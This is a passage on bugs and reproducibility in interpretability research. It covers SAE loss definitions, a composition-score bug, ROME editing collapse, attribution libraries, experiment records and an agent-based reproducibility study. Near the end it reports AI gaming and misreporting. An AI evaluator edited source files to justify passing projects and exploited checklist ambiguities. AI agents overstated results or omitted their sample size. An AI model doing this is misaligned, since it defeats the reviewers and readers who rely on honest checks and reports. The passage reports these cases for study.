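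A commenter also questioned whether the loss increases were small, comparing an increase of 0.3, about what Bloom saw in the last layer, with the gap between a Pythia model of roughly 410 million parameters and one of 2.8 billion. Another participant guessed that something like this was true but objected that the datasets and tokenisers were too different for a direct comparison. Bloom welcomed the point and proposed describing the scores as good only relative to his previous results.

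### What "squared error" means

Marks and Bloom also reported different squared errors, because they had defined the quantity differently. Bloom's training loss, as Marks described it, was

$$\frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $f$ is the vector of feature activations and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Marks's version left out the variance. The divisor affects more than the reported number, because it changes how strongly training favours sparse solutions in layers with larger activations. Suppose that every activation in a layer doubles, and the features and reconstructions double with it. The sparsity penalty then doubles, but the error term depends on the divisor:

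| Divisor of the squared error | Error term becomes | Relative weight of sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times larger | halves |
| Variance of $x$ | unchanged | doubles |
| Length of the centred $x$ | 2 times larger | unchanged |

All of these appear in discussions of the same SAEs. Bloom's post cites a remark by Georg Lang that the squared error grows quadratically with the size of the activations and the penalty only linearly, so the pressure towards sparsity is weaker in later layers. Lang's argument fits a loss with no divisor. Marks drew the opposite conclusion from the variance. Another commenter quoted a line of Bloom's code that takes a square root before dividing and asked why, but got no answer. The square root would make the divisor a length and cancel the effect.

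The number of active features rises from 12 in the first layer to 71 in the tenth, and Bloom thought Lang's remark would explain the rise. If the quoted line is the code that trained the SAEs, the remark can't explain it, and the rise may reflect how GPT-2 represents text in its later layers. Someone comparing sparsity across layers would need to find out which loss was used before interpreting the trend.

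Marks and Bloom both averaged the squared error over the entries of the activation vector, whereas the usual definition sums it. Activation vectors in GPT-2 small have 768 entries, so Marks's error of 0.069 for layer 1 would be 53 by the usual definition. Bloom used $\lambda = 8 \times 10^{-5}$. A researcher who copied that value into code that sums over entries would apply a penalty 768 times too weak relative to the error, and would probably get an SAE with far too many active features. Marks suggested that variance explained is easier to interpret than squared error, but Bloom's missing mean shows that its formula needs to be stated too.

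### A composition score that favoured the expected answer

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied how attention heads in a two-layer model use each other's output. Their main example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It relies on a head in the first layer that moves information from each token to the next position. They measured such connections with a composition score. For a second-layer head that uses a first-layer head's output in its keys, the score is

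$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}\,W_{OV}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_F},$$

where $W_{QK}$ is the matrix with which the later head compares tokens, $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that determines what the earlier head writes, and the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The published diagram showed strong composition between the induction heads and one first-layer head, the structure the paper went on to explain, and had no visible fault. After publication, the team learned of a bug in a library it had written for multiplying low-rank matrices quickly. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, added a correction but did not state how the bug was found.

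The library used a shortcut that moves a matrix from one end of a product to the other. The trace and the nonzero eigenvalues of $AB$ and $BA$ are the same, so the shortcut is valid for them. It is not valid for the Frobenius norm. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $AB$ is the zero matrix, with norm 0, while $BA = A$, with norm 1. Both products have zero trace and only zero eigenvalues, so a test of the library that compared traces or eigenvalues would have passed.

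According to Olah, the faulty score happened to measure how much of an induction head's query comes from the subspace into which the earlier head moved data. Induction heads should have this property, so the score picked them out and suppressed other kinds of composition. Researchers have little reason to look for an error that makes the expected pattern clearer.

The bug affected one diagram. In the corrected version, the connection to the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The paper's account of how induction heads work still holds, but its description of this model as having significant composition with only one first-layer head is wrong.

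### Mixed key vectors in ROME

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, changes a fact in a language model by editing one weight matrix in an MLP. Both interpretability researchers and people who want to update a model use it. In early 2024, several groups reported that certain single edits made the model lose its general abilities and sometimes repeat one word endlessly. Researchers called these disabling edits, and they seemed to be a limitation of the method.

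Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, made thousands of separate edits to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using CounterFact, a set of false facts for testing edits. They recorded the size of each weight change and the variety of words in the edited model's output. Some edits formed a separate cluster with much larger weight changes. Gupta and colleagues found nothing in the mathematics of ROME that would produce this cluster, so they compared the code with the published formula.

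ROME describes a fact by a key $k$, the vector that represents the prompt inside the MLP, and a value $v$, the vector that the matrix should return for it. The published update to the matrix $W$ is

$$\Delta = (v - Wk)\,\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k},$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. The key $k$ is an average over versions of the prompt with random text in front, so that the edit will also work in other contexts. The code, however, used the key of the bare prompt, $k_o$, in two of the places where the formula has $k$:

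$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = (v - Wk_o)\,\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k_o}.$$

The published denominator can be small only if $k$ is small, but the one in the code is also small when $k$ and $k_o$ point in nearly unrelated directions. If $C$ is the identity matrix, $k = (1, 0)$ and $k_o = (0.1, 1)$, the published denominator is 1 and the one in the code is 0.1, so the edited matrix changes its output for $k$ by ten times the intended amount.

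For the bare prompt, the faulty code produces the intended output. Multiplying $\Delta_{\text{code}}$ by $k_o$ cancels the fraction and leaves $v - Wk_o$, so the edited matrix returns exactly $v$. A check that the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt will therefore pass. Gupta and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In separate edits, the original code made the new fact more probable than the old one in 99.92% of cases, slightly more often than the corrected code did.

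*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, a second paper from 2024, traced the collapse to the same inconsistency. It found that in the facts that trigger the collapse, the subject is usually the first token of the prompt. In the bare prompt, that token can attend only to itself. With text in front, it also attends to other tokens, so its two keys can be very different.

Gupta and colleagues tested r-ROME, a version that uses $k$ throughout, and p-ROME, which uses $k_o$ throughout. The score combines how well the edit works, transfers to paraphrases and leaves unrelated facts unchanged.

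| Model and edits | Original code | r-ROME | p-ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 5,000 edits, each on a fresh model | 89.32 | 92.22 | 91.42 |
| GPT-2 XL, 5,000 edits, each on a fresh model | 89.35 | 89.18 | 87.15 |
| GPT-J, 5,000 edits in sequence on one model | 57.53 | 80.20 | 75.64 |

The bug barely affects scores averaged over separate edits, because disabling edits are rare and still succeed on the edited prompt. Fixing it made the score slightly worse on GPT-2 XL. The original results for single edits therefore remain valid, but the fix changed the conclusion of later work on collapse, which had mistaken a coding error for a weakness of the method. Both versions that use one key consistently do far better when edits are made in sequence, so consistency seems to matter more than the choice of key.

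How often the problem appeared may also have depended on the test data. Gupta and Anumanchipalli reported on an early project page for *Rebuilding ROME* that collapse occurred only with edits from the CounterFact dataset, not with those from zsRE. This claim is weak evidence because the later abstract doesn't include it. If it is right, someone who tested the code only on zsRE would have seen no sign of the problem.

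With the fixed code, Gupta and colleagues still saw the model's abilities decline as edits accumulated. The bug accounted for sudden collapse from one edit, but this gradual damage has other causes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, write that sequential editing still often causes catastrophic collapse through mechanisms that remain poorly understood.

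### Attribution libraries that disagree

Attribution methods divide a model's output among the parts of its input. Two libraries that implement the same method can produce different attributions, or differ in whether they report those attributions as correct. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* compares the DeepLIFT/SHAP implementations in tangermeme, a library for models of DNA sequences, and Captum, a general attribution library for PyTorch. The comparison uses BPNet, a network that predicts where a protein binds to DNA.

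DeepLIFT/SHAP compares the input with reference inputs, in this case shuffled versions of the same sequence. It works backwards through the network as an ordinary gradient calculation does, but at each nonlinear layer it replaces the gradient with the change in output divided by the change in input. The attributions then have to satisfy

$$\sum_i A_i\,(x_i - r_i) = f(x) - f(r),$$

where $x$ is the input, $r$ the reference and $A_i$ the multiplier for entry $i$. The difference between the two sides, called the convergence delta, should be zero apart from rounding.

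The developers first explained BPNet's prediction of the total amount of binding. Captum and tangermeme gave identical attributions, but tangermeme reported convergence deltas of around $10^{-7}$, while Captum reported values between −2.3 and −3.8. The deltas differed because of a correction for DNA, where one letter at a position rules out the other three. The equation that the delta checks no longer holds after this correction. Captum computes the delta after applying the correction, whereas tangermeme computes it before. Without the correction, Captum's deltas were also around $10^{-7}$. A user who relied on Captum's check would have rejected correct attributions.

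The reverse problem, wrong attributions with no error, arose for BPNet's other output, the shape of the binding along the sequence. To explain this output, the developers condensed its 1,000 values into one number with a small custom layer that multiplies each value by its softmax probability. Both libraries replace gradients only for nonlinear layers on a list, which doesn't include custom layers, so tangermeme used the layer's ordinary gradient. It printed a warning, and its convergence deltas were between 0.66 and 1.40.

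For example, if a layer computes $f(x) = x^2$, moving the input from a reference of 1 to 3 changes the output by 8. DeepLIFT/SHAP uses the multiplier 8/2 = 4, which gives an attribution of 4 × 2 = 8. If the layer is missing from the list, the library uses the gradient at 3, which is 6, and the attribution is 12 instead of 8.

Adding the layer to tangermeme's list initially caused a crash, because the replacement rule requires a layer's input and output to have the same size, and this layer reduced 1,000 numbers to one. The developers moved the final sum out of the layer and registered only the multiplication. The deltas then fell to around $10^{-7}$.

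No published finding depended on this comparison, and the developers were documenting their own library. The check applies well beyond DNA models, since many interpretability studies define a custom output to explain. It works like adding up direct logit attributions and comparing the sum with the logit difference. If both libraries omitted the same layer, their attributions would agree but be wrong, and the check would still detect the omission.

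### Who found the errors

The people who found these errors had different relationships to the work.

| Error | Layer at fault | Who found it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | backend | the researcher training the SAE | nothing published |
| GELU in GPT-2 | model code | the publisher, within four months | neuron activations |
| Ghost gradients | training code | a reader, within a day | the explanation for few dead features |
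| SAE loss on long texts | metric (choice of test data) | other researchers, in public comments | the range of texts on which the SAEs work |
| Composition score | metric (matrix library) | not stated; the publisher disclosed it | one diagram and part of its interpretation |
| ROME keys | method | other researchers, about two years later | the reason for sudden collapse |
| Unregistered layer | method (attribution library) | an automatic warning | nothing published |

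Public code made several of these discoveries possible. The reader of Bloom's post and the researchers who examined ROME could compare a line of code with the formula it was supposed to implement. Riggs and Marks also needed the SAE weights. Automatic checks flagged only the unregistered layer and the change in Transformers 4.54, which nnterp's loading checks caught. Most of the other discoveries began when someone thought a number looked wrong.

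The list is biased because it includes only errors that someone found and disclosed. Researchers tend to investigate when weights stay frozen or a model repeats one word, but often don't when an error improves a result or confirms what they expected. Suppose a field makes 100 errors that worsen results and 100 that make them look better, and researchers find 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. Most known errors would then have worsened results, but 80 of the 100 undiscovered ones would have made them look better. These numbers are invented, but a bias in this direction is plausible. The composition score error, for example, could easily have stayed hidden.

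The main conclusion survived in most of the published cases, but teams may be more willing to announce corrections that leave their conclusions intact. These cases therefore can't show how often errors overturn findings. Systematic audits, which rerun released code whether or not anyone suspects a problem, are better suited to that question.

People who rely on published work may miss errors that have been disclosed. OpenAI's notice is in a README, and the explanation for the SAE losses is in a comment thread. Bloom put his corrections at the top of his post, but a later passage still attributes the low share of dead features to ghost gradients. The 2021 paper has a correction box beside its diagram, but a sentence below it still describes significant composition with only one first-layer head, so a reader who quotes that sentence will repeat the error.

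## What must be recorded to rerun a result

Bloom and Marks got very different losses from the same SAEs because their test texts differed in length. An interpretability result depends on about a dozen such conditions. Many are defaults that the researcher never set, so they are easy to leave out of a paper.

### A sample record

Take an invented experiment on GPT-2 small. A researcher averages the residual stream over the tokens of 1,000 positive film reviews, does the same for 1,000 negative ones, subtracts the second average from the first and scales the difference to length 1. She then adds 8 times this steering vector to the stream on 200 other prompts, and reports the average rise in the log-probability of "good" as the next token. Her record could look like this:

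| Item | Entry | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | `openai-community/gpt2` and the commit hash of the revision | the name alone loads the newest revision, which may have other weights or settings |
| Analysis code | commit hash | the public script may be newer than the one that produced the number |
| Tokenizer and start of text | tokenizer from the same revision, one end-of-text token before each text | every real token moves one place earlier and gets another position vector |
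| Dataset | name, commit hash, row numbers, stored order | "the first 1,000" means other reviews if the publisher reorders or deletes rows |
| Text length | first 128 tokens | long reviews get more weight in the average |
| Library versions | lock file | an update changes what a layer returns |
| Weight processing | none | on centred weights, a strength of 8 has a different effect |
| Hook point | output of block 6, counting from 0, all positions | a reader who counts from 1 steers a layer too early |
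| Number format | float32 for model and vector | in bfloat16, small additions to large entries disappear |
| Attention code | eager | logits move by up to about 0.0005 |
| Batch | 16 texts, padded on the right, padding left out of averages | padding tokens enter the steering vector |
| Seed | 0, used only to draw the 200 prompts, with their row numbers | the average covers other prompts |
| Hardware | GPU model and driver version | the last digits change |

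The record must include the commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one exact state of a repository, for each model and dataset loaded from Hugging Face. Repository owners can upload a new version under the old name, and Hugging Face's loading functions fetch the newest version unless the user passes a hash. The record must also state whether a start-of-text token was added. Hugging Face's tokenizer for GPT-2 doesn't add one, while TransformerLens does by default, so two correct scripts can give the model different inputs.

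Some entries matter much more than others. Suppose the effect of steering varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. An average over 200 prompts then has a standard error of 0.07, so two random draws of 200 prompts typically give averages about 0.1 apart. Changing the attention code moves the result by only a few ten-thousandths. Recording the prompts is therefore more useful than recording the GPU. Saving the prompts' row numbers is safer than saving only the seed, because a library update can change which rows a seed selects.

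The number format can matter more than its place in the table suggests. The steering vector has 768 entries and a norm of 8, so a typical entry has a magnitude of about 0.29. In bfloat16, adding a number that small to a value near 200 leaves the value unchanged.

### Trained SAEs are more sensitive

In the steering experiment the seed only selects prompts, but in SAE training it sets the starting weights and usually the data order, both of which can affect which features the SAE learns. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) measured the effect on layer 6 of GPT-2 small. Yeung trained an SAE with 12,288 features on 20 million stored tokens, then retrained it with one condition changed. A feature counted as recovered if its activations on held-out text had a correlation above 0.9 with those of some feature in the new SAE. The count included only features active on more than 0.1% of tokens.

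| Change before retraining | Features recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| A millionth of the stored numbers, each by the smallest step float32 allows | 70.5% |
| All stored numbers rounded to float16 | 60.6% |
| Language model run in bfloat16 | 51.2% |
| Different seed | 23.0% |

The result in the first row held on both an Apple M5 laptop and an Nvidia A100, so SAE training can be rerun exactly. The second row shows that a small change is enough to prevent an exact rerun. Much of this sensitivity seems to depend on when the change occurs, because small differences early in training have time to grow. In one set of runs, a relative change of one part in ten million to the first batch left 64.7% of features recovered, while the same change halfway through training left 99.9%.

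The share of variance that the SAE failed to explain was 0.1355 for both the original SAE and the float16 one, and 0.1356 after the bfloat16 run. A reader may therefore be able to reproduce a result about reconstruction quality from an incomplete record. To check a claim that feature 4,107 responds to legal text, the reader needs either a complete record or the SAE's weights. Releasing the weights also saves the reader from retraining the SAE.

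These percentages depend on the setup. Lowering the correlation cutoff from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the 70.5% to 89.8%, so most of the missing features had shifted somewhat rather than vanished. With ten times as much training, recovery after a change of seed rose from 23.0% to 42.3%. The large public SAEs were trained on far more data than Yeung's, so their gaps are probably smaller.

A seed may also fail to fix the order of the data. Yeung's code derives the order from the seed alone, but in other pipelines it also depends on a buffer. The model card for Bloom's SAEs, jbloom's *GPT2-Small-SAEs*, describes a buffer of about 500,000 tokens that the code refilled and shuffled whenever half of it was used, so the buffer's size affects the order. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that Google trained its SAEs for Gemma 2 in several jobs that read from a shared buffer. The jobs ran at different speeds, so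 they did not all see the same data or the same order. No seed could restore that order, and only the released weights provide the same features.

### Notebooks

Researchers often publish an analysis as a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines text, cells of code and their output. A notebook shows the path from data to figure better than a script, because the reader can see the intermediate values. But users can run the cells in any order, and variables stay in memory between runs, so the saved document may not match the computation that produced its figures. Pimentel, Murta and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden state in *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, and trace it to cells that someone ran twice, edited or deleted.

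In a steering notebook, one cell might contain `layer = 6` and the next `layer += 1`. If the researcher runs the second cell twice, the vector comes from layer 8, but anyone who runs the notebook from top to bottom gets layer 7. She might change the steering strength from 8 to 4 in a cell without rerunning it, and the figure below would still show the effect of 8. Or she might run the cell that set the tokenizer to pad on the left and then delete it. Jupyter numbers every run, so repeated and deleted cells leave gaps in the numbering, but editing a cell without rerunning it leaves no trace.

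Pimentel and colleagues collected 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub and tried to run the 863,878 whose Python version and cell order they could determine. Of these, 24.11% ran without an error, and 4.03% reproduced the saved output. About three quarters of the notebooks with a clear order had gaps in their numbering, and more than a third had cells out of order. Outputs were compared character by character, so a printed date was enough to fail a notebook.

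The team later repeated the test with isolated environments, several cell orders and comparisons that ignored differences such as dates. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) reports that the reproducibility rate rose from 4.90% to 15.04% and attributes the increase to the cell orders. So some of the original failures came from how the team ran the notebooks.

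In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2023) tested automatically whether notebooks behind published papers could be rerun. Of 22,578 Python notebooks, 15,817 came with a standard file that declared their dependencies. All the dependencies could be installed for 10,388 of these, but only 1,203 ran to the end, and 879 gave identical results. The 879 are 8.5% of the notebooks whose dependencies installed, or 3.9% of all the Python notebooks.

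*A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) is much smaller but gives clearer reasons for failure. Of its 19 notebooks, two were fully reproducible and 15 were not. Eleven of the 15 failed because data files were missing, and the other four had import errors or incompatible dependencies. Recording exact library versions would have helped with few of these failures. In an interpretability notebook, the missing data could be a folder of prompts or a trained probe on the researcher's own disk.

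Restarting the notebook and running every cell in order before release removes hidden state and takes only computing time. Keeping the outputs in the released file lets readers compare their own numbers with the originals. Neither step records the library versions, which the notebook format doesn't store.

### Lock files and containers

A requirements file lists the libraries a project imports, sometimes with exact versions. A lock file lists the exact version of every package in the environment, including the packages those libraries depend on. For example, an interpretability project may import only TransformerLens, which depends on Transformers and PyTorch. If the researcher fixes only the TransformerLens version, installing the project six months later can bring in a different version of Transformers with different model code.

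Without a lock file, an old notebook may end up running on TransformerLens 3.0, which changes how models are loaded. According to Larson, the new loading call has no equivalent for several old options, including the one that loads only the first few layers. Short model names such as "gpt2" still work but produce a warning, and the next major version will not accept them. These changes stop the program or print a message, whereas the change in what Transformers layers return caused no error or warning.

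A lock file preserves bugs in the packages it pins. If it pins PyTorch 2.3, for example, the encoder weights of Simon's SAE would not update in any rerun on an Apple GPU, and every rerun would reach the same poor loss.

A container image packages a program with its libraries and with the operating-system files that a lock file leaves out. The container still uses the GPU and GPU driver of the machine it runs on, so the last digits of a result can change between machines. Many containers download the model when they start, so they need a revision hash for it, just as a notebook does.

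A different approach is to store the activations, so that later analyses don't run the model at all. The three practices protect against different changes:

| Source of change | Lock file | Container | Cached activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library versions | covered | covered | covered for the model run, not for the analysis |
| Operating-system files | not covered | covered | covered for the model run |
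| GPU and driver | not covered | not covered | covered for the model run |
| Model revision | not covered | covered if the image contains the weights | covered |
| Dataset rows and order | not covered | covered if the image contains the data | covered if the file includes the tokens |
| Order of notebook cells | not covered | not covered | not covered |

Cached activations are enough for a probe or an SAE, which only read values. Patching and steering change a value and then run the rest of the model, so they need a working model even when activations are cached.

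### What cached activations cost

One million tokens of GPT-2 small's residual stream, at one layer and in float32, take

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 768 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 3.07 \text{ GB}.$$

One million tokens of text take 2 MB at two bytes per token, while storing their residual stream at all 13 layer boundaries takes 40 GB. Bloom trained each of his SAEs on 300 million tokens. Storing the activations for all of them would have taken 922 GB per layer, but he used a buffer of 500,000 tokens, which took about 1.5 GB.

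Larger models need more storage per token, and projects differ on whether to save activations. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, reports 8K bytes of activations per token, 4,096 times the size of the text. Its developers generated activations as training needed them and saved none. Google's Gemma Scope team stored activations in float32, in files of 10 to 20 GiB, because storage was cheaper than regenerating the data for every new SAE. To train one SAE on Gemma 2 9B without waiting for data, the team had to read more than 1 GiB per second from disk.

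Reusing a smaller set of stored activations saves disk space. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B with a fixed amount of training and varied the number of distinct activations. For an SAE with about 16,000 features, 20 million activations replayed 64 times explained nearly as much variance as 1.28 billion fresh ones, with a difference of less than 0.005. At 8,192 bytes per token, the smaller set takes up 164 GB instead of 10.5 TB. An SAE with about 128,000 features needed 160 million activations to get as close.

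Replaying data changes which features an SAE learns. In Yeung's experiments, two SAEs with the same seed shared only 84% to 86% of their features when one was trained on fresh text and the other on replayed text. Anyone who trains on a replayed store should therefore record the store's size.

Storing fewer bits per number also saves space. Yeung compared running an existing SAE on a compressed cache with training a new SAE from it.

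| Storage format | Size of a million tokens | Features nearly unchanged in an existing SAE | Features recovered by a retrained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 3.07 GB | 100% | 100% |
| float16 | 1.54 GB | 100% | 59.3% |
| 8 bits, standardised and rotated | 0.77 GB | 100% | 52.7% |
| 4 bits, standardised and rotated | 0.39 GB | 100% | 37.7% |
| 4 bits, one scale per token | 0.39 GB | 36.7% | 16.0% |

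"Nearly unchanged" means that the feature's activations on the compressed data correlate above 0.9 with its activations on the original data. The retraining figures are averages over three seeds, so the float16 figure differs slightly from the single-seed figure of 60.6%.

The last format fails because a few coordinates of the stream are much larger than the rest. They set the step size for the whole token, so many smaller entries round to zero. Subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before rounding prevents most of this loss, and Yeung found that the extra rotation gave no measurable further benefit at 4 bits. Float16 seems to be enough for reading activations with a released SAE, but the exact bytes matter when others need to be able to repeat an SAE's training.

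The main drawback of a cache is that it preserves any error in the run that produced it. If the code gave the padded texts of a GPT-2 batch the wrong positions, every SAE and probe trained on the file inherits the mistake, so comparing them won't reveal it. The file's number format can also hide a loss of precision. Yeung ran GPT-2 in bfloat16 and saved the result in float32, so the file looked like a full-precision one. In all three seeds, a new SAE recovered fewer features from this file than from an 8-bit copy of a true float32 run. A record should therefore give the number format of both the model run and the file.

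Some errors occur when reading the cache. Gemma Scope's files hold raw bytes, which don't identify their own layout. A run of 3,072 bytes could be one token of GPT-2 in float32 or two tokens in float16. Activations can also become misaligned with their tokens. To check that the pipeline would detect this, Yeung compared the cache with itself, which gave a correlation of exactly 1, and then with a copy shifted by one token, which gave 0.15 to 0.38. Comparing a cache with itself can't reveal a fault that affects both copies, so a cache also needs a parity test against a fresh run of the reference model.

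A small cache can be enough to run such a test years later. For ten 20-token prompts, all 13 residual stream states of GPT-2 small take 8 MB in float32. Anyone who reruns the experiment can recompute these values in their own environment and compare them with the stored ones before trusting the result.

### Pinned versions or current ones

The argument for pinning (fixing every version) is that it most clearly shows whether the researcher's code produces the published number. If a rerun on current versions gives a different number, the cause could be the analysis, the model code or any of the underlying libraries. With the old environment, a reader can first confirm the published number, then update packages in groups until it changes. This is especially helpful in interpretability because the field's main dependency, Transformers, changes quickly.

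The argument for rerunning with current versions is that a result should not depend on one set of packages. A finding that appears only with an old version of Transformers may come from a bug that later versions fixed. A rerun with pinned versions would reproduce the finding even then, just as it would reproduce a study that ran Llama 3.1 with the wrong rotary base. Pinned environments also become harder to install over time. Samuel and Mietchen could not install the declared dependencies of about a third of the notebooks they tried, and new GPUs often need newer versions of PyTorch than an old lock file allows. People who want to build on the result will usually have current versions.

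Pinning dependencies tests computational reproducibility, while updating them gives weak evidence of correctness, since an unchanged number may only mean that the same bug is still there. A changed number is more informative, but only if someone can still produce the old one, so it makes sense to release the lock file and also run the tests on current versions.

That is reasonable to ask of library developers, who need automatic tests for every new release anyway. It is harder for the author of a paper, who may have moved on by the time Transformers changes. Providing a lock file and 8 MB of reference activations takes that author almost no effort and lets someone else do the later testing. If an experiment takes minutes, rerunning it on the newest versions before publication is also easy. For SAE training, comparing features between versions would mislead, since a change in the last digits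 is enough to alter them, so comparing reconstruction error would be fairer.

### What researchers release

Released SAEs usually come with a description of their training, but descriptions of the same SAE can include different details. The page for the first of Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs on the website Neuronpedia, *0-RES-JB*, lists the hook point `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, float32, the dataset, 24,576 features, the ReLU activation function and a context size of 128. The model card gives the learning rate, the sparsity coefficient, the number of tokens and the shuffling scheme, but not the context size. Someone with only the card could easily evaluate the SAE on long texts, as Marks did. Together, these entries still don't identify the revision of GPT-2, the start-of-text policy or the weight processing.

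The card also lists ghost gradients as the SAEs' method for avoiding dead features, but the code for those gradients was faulty. A reader who rebuilt the SAEs from the card with a correct implementation would therefore train them differently. Only the commit hash of the training code identifies the version that ran.

Papers vary more in how much they record. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives a fairly full account in an appendix, which lists the graphics card, processor and operating system (an RTX 3080 in a Windows 11 laptop), Python 3.13 and PyTorch 2.10, and a separate MATLAB setup for verification. Tables link each of the five models and their SAEs to a Hugging Face repository and specify whether each SAE reads the residual stream before or after a block. Adding a commit hash to each link would also fix the version.

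Yeung's release is close to the other extreme. It includes a script for each group of experiments, the records of 119 training runs, the saved evaluation files, and a program that rebuilds the appendix tables from those files, which avoids copying by hand, a common source of error. Another program checks the numbers in the captions. However, no manifest covers the runs that built the GPT-2 caches, on which most of the results depend. Yeung did rebuild one stored piece of a cache and got the same bits, which suggests that those runs could be repeated on the same machine.

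Software that writes the record automatically is more dependable than a researcher's memory. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes a library for training cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that reconstruct MLP outputs from MLP inputs at several layers. Its activation files can run to several terabytes, so the library compresses them in chunks. It saves each layer's scale factors in the same chunk as the activations. If the factors were in a separate file that got lost, the activations would still load, but at the wrong scale.

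## How often released interpretability code reproduces its results

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) used an AI evaluator called MechEvalAgent to rerun 30 pieces of mechanistic interpretability research. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. That is different from the share of published findings that don't reproduce, which the study did not measure.

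### How the evaluator worked

AI agents wrote 20 of the 30 projects for the study. Ten of these were attempts to replicate known results, such as how a small network does modular addition, and ten answered open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten projects were repositories that human researchers released with their papers, including the one for ROME.

MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It answers a checklist of pass-or-fail questions in three areas:

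- Coherence covers whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code follows the plan, and whether the report includes error bars or statistical tests.
- Reproducibility covers the quality of the code and the outcome of a rerun. The evaluator checks whether each block of code runs, computes what its description states, avoids repeating other blocks and serves the project's goal. Then an agent in a fresh session repeats the experiment from the plan and the code, without access to the report. Another agent compares the new numbers with the old ones and allows a deviation of 5%.
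- Generalisability covers whether the finding holds on at least one new example and one new model, and whether a new method works on a similar task.

The team ran every evaluation three times and counted a check as passed only if it passed all three times. Three human experts worked through the same checklists, taking 2.2 hours per project on average.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Projects with at least one reproducibility failure | over 90% |
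| Projects with at least one coherence failure | 80% |
| Code-quality ("execution") checks failed | 60% |
| Projects that failed the check for error bars or statistical tests | 80% |
| Failures found by the experts that the evaluator also found | 67 of 87 |
| Further failures that only the evaluator found | 51 |

The evaluator agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checks. Bai and colleagues also tested two restricted versions, one that read only the final report and one that read the whole repository but could not run it. Agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average, and both versions marked too many projects as failing. Part of this drop is unavoidable, since nobody can reliably tell whether code runs without running it. The drop still suggests that reading a paper and its code is a poor substitute for rerunning the code.

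In one of the 51 extra failures, an AI agent had tried to replicate a published circuit, a subset of a model's components that researchers think produces one behaviour. This circuit completes acronyms, for example "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer". The agent reported a logit correlation of 0.66 as a measure of the circuit's quality, but the rerun gave 0.72. The agent's code had used only the first 20 examples, which its report did not mention, while the rerun used the whole dataset. All three evaluation runs found the discrepancy, but the human expert had found nothing wrong.

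The gap is small for a sample of 20 examples. If the metric is a single correlation across examples and its true value is 0.72, then 95% of random samples of that size would give a value between about 0.41 and 0.88, and about three in four would fall outside the 5% tolerance. The 0.66 is therefore not evidence of a bug in the calculation. The fault was in the report, which left out the sample size and so would have led readers to think the number was more precise than it was.

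Other failures were more serious. An AI agent studying how GPT-2 picks the right name in a sentence wrote that its results strongly supported its hypothesis, although its circuit had recovered −4.2% of the model's performance. Among the human-written repositories, one about removing concepts from models lacked the code for its probes and adversarial tests. Another, about how models track characters' beliefs, included a notebook that would not open because the file lacked closing braces.

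### What the failure rates measure

Because AI agents wrote two thirds of the projects, the headline rates mostly describe those agents' work. The code-quality check also counts harmless errors. Agents often fixed an early error, such as a wrong array shape, in a later block but left the failed block in the notebook. The check for repeated code is even less reliable, since the evaluator and the experts agreed on only 30% to 40% of projects. Unlike the experts, the evaluator flagged cases where an agent copied a block to run it on new inputs.

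Requiring a check to pass all three runs further raises the number of failures. If the evaluator wrongly failed a sound check in 10% of runs, independently each time, this rule would fail 27% of sound checks, while a majority vote would fail about 3%. The three runs agreed more than 90% of the time on most checks, so the rule can't have added many failures there. But most failures were in code quality, which Bai and colleagues don't include among the areas they describe as mostly stable. With a majority vote, more checks passed, and agreement with the experts rose to 89.4%.

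One argument for the strict rule is that the evaluator was often lenient. Bai and colleagues report that Claude Code tended to avoid giving negative feedback and used ambiguities in the checklist to pass projects. In early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass. The strict rule counts any failure, which corrects for this leniency but also counts every false alarm.

Counting projects instead of checks also makes the results look worse. Each project gets about ten reproducibility checks, so if each check had an independent 20% chance of failing, 89% of projects would fail at least one.

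The three experts in the human comparison co-wrote the paper, and only one of them reviewed each project, so the study can't show how often two experts would agree. The same experts gave the evaluator's explanations an average score above 4.7 out of 5. The 51 extra failures are disagreements between the evaluator and an expert, and some may be false alarms about repeated code. The paper's appendix gives an average of 4.57 extra issues per project, which would make 137 in total, so the two figures must count different things.

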